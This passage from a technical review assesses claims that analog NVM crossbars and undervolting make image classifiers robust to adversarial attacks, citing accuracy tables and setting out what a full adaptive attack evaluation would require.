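Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020), in *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, found that access to the hardware removed most of the protection. They simulated crossbars whose wires and devices distort the results. Unlike the noise on the IBM chip, these distortions are a fixed function of the inputs and weights. The table gives accuracy under 30-step PGD for the crossbar with the largest errors:

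| Data and ℓ∞ budget | Exact digital chip | Analog, attacker unaware of the hardware | Analog, attacker has a matching crossbar |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1/255 | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% |
| CIFAR-100, 1/255 | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% |

On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of one brightness level, the analog chip's gain over the digital chip shrank from 35 points to 9. The gain almost disappeared at two levels, while the usual budget is eight.

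The results for an unaware attacker are weak evidence of how the defense would fare against a weight holder who knows about it. In the same test, stochastic activation pruning kept 64.26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 1/255, more than the analog chip, even though an attack that averaged gradients had already broken that defense. Simply rounding the input to 4 bits gave 55.29%, about the same as the analog chip.

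The attack could also have been stronger. Roy and colleagues ran the forward pass on the simulated crossbar but computed the derivatives as if the arithmetic were exact. The simulator is a small neural network, so an attacker could compute gradients through it too, which would probably lower the 28.84%.

The attacker needs a good description of the hardware. Using the crossbar with the largest errors to attack the one with the smallest left the model with 43.45% accuracy, a weaker attack than assuming exact arithmetic, which left it with 17.56%. But those two crossbars differed in design, and two copies of the same chip should be much more alike.

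*Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (Bhattacharjee and Panda, 2020) reported a more favorable result. In its simulations, FGSM with a perturbation limit of 0.05 lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 49.83 points in software. On a small crossbar, accuracy fell by 39.81 points when the attacker computed the perturbations in software and by 39.06 when the attacker used the crossbar, so access to the hardware gave no advantage.

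Two features of the test weaken this result. FGSM takes only one step, and Bhattacharjee and Panda measure the drop from the accuracy before the attack, which is lower on the crossbar. A network that falls from 80% to 40% loses 10 points fewer than one that falls from 90% to 40%, but both are equally accurate under attack.

Analog hardware might still make adversarially trained networks more robust. In *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested such networks on simulated crossbars. Under attack at 8/255, one CIFAR-10 network had 42.2% accuracy on a crossbar, compared with 37.69% on a digital chip, but the crossbar lowered its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 75.22% to 69.27%. On average, adversarially trained networks lost about twice as much accuracy on unaltered pictures as ordinary networks did when run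 on the crossbars.

The attackers in that study didn't know about the analog hardware. Tao and colleagues also replaced the crossbar's errors with Gaussian noise of the same mean and spread, and robustness improved only about half as much. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from systematic distortion, which an attacker with the chip can reproduce.

### What a full test would need

A full adaptive attack on an analog chip would combine the IBM team's measurements with the methods that broke software noise:

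1. **Measure the target chip.** The attacker estimates the effective weights and repeats this as the conductances drift.
2. **Average the gradients.** The attacker uses EOT, with more runs per step until accuracy stops falling. The chip is slow for this, because each step depends on the one before. The attacker could do most of the work on a digital copy with the estimated weights and simulated fresh noise, then check the finished pictures on the chip.
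3. **Check the attack.** With the noise in the digital copy frozen, PGD should succeed on nearly every picture, since the network had no adversarial training.
4. **Use the right comparison.** The evaluator should report robust accuracy at a standard budget for the chip, for the same retrained network on digital hardware, and for an adversarially trained network.

The test should also allow repeated tries, since part of the noise is fresh each time.

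Lammie and colleagues used a single chip, so their experiment didn't test their claim that adversarial examples are specific to one chip and therefore not useful for attacking many devices. Programming errors scatter around the same intended weights on every chip, so an attacker targeting other people's chips could take the extra step of simulating many chips and averaging gradients over them to find an input change that works on most. A proper test would try such changes on several physical chips.

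### Faults during training only

Ordinary digital chips can also produce random errors if they run at too low a voltage, which slows their transistors until some results arrive late. *Using Undervolting as an On-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (2021) uses these errors during inference to detect adversarial inputs and reports detection rates above 90%. It argues that the errors are hard to predict because they depend on the individual device. That argument is weaker when the attacker owns the device and can measure its errors.

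Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, instead lower the voltage only during training. They trained three small networks on an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, reducing the voltage from 1.031 to as little as 0.806 volts, and estimate power savings of 34–39%. The finished networks run at normal voltage and are deterministic.

Nearly all the faults affected the least significant digits of a number. A trained network was about as accurate at low voltage as at normal voltage, so lowering the voltage during inference would have added little useful noise on this card. During training, the small errors enter every calculation and can change the network's final weights.

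Omidi and colleagues attacked the finished networks with 100 steps of PGD, using the actual weights. The networks trained at low voltage were more robust at every attack budget where either version kept any accuracy, including when both versions had adversarial training. The gain was smaller for MobileNetV3, the deepest of the three networks.

This is a fairer test for a weight holder than most of the analog experiments, because the attacker has the exact model and there is no noise to average out. The evidence is preliminary because the study gives robustness only as curves, uses one type of attack, and doesn't report variation between training runs. Tiny numerical errors can change how training proceeds, much as a new random seed would, so some of the difference may be chance. Training each network several times at both voltages and adding AutoAttack would test whether the gain is real.
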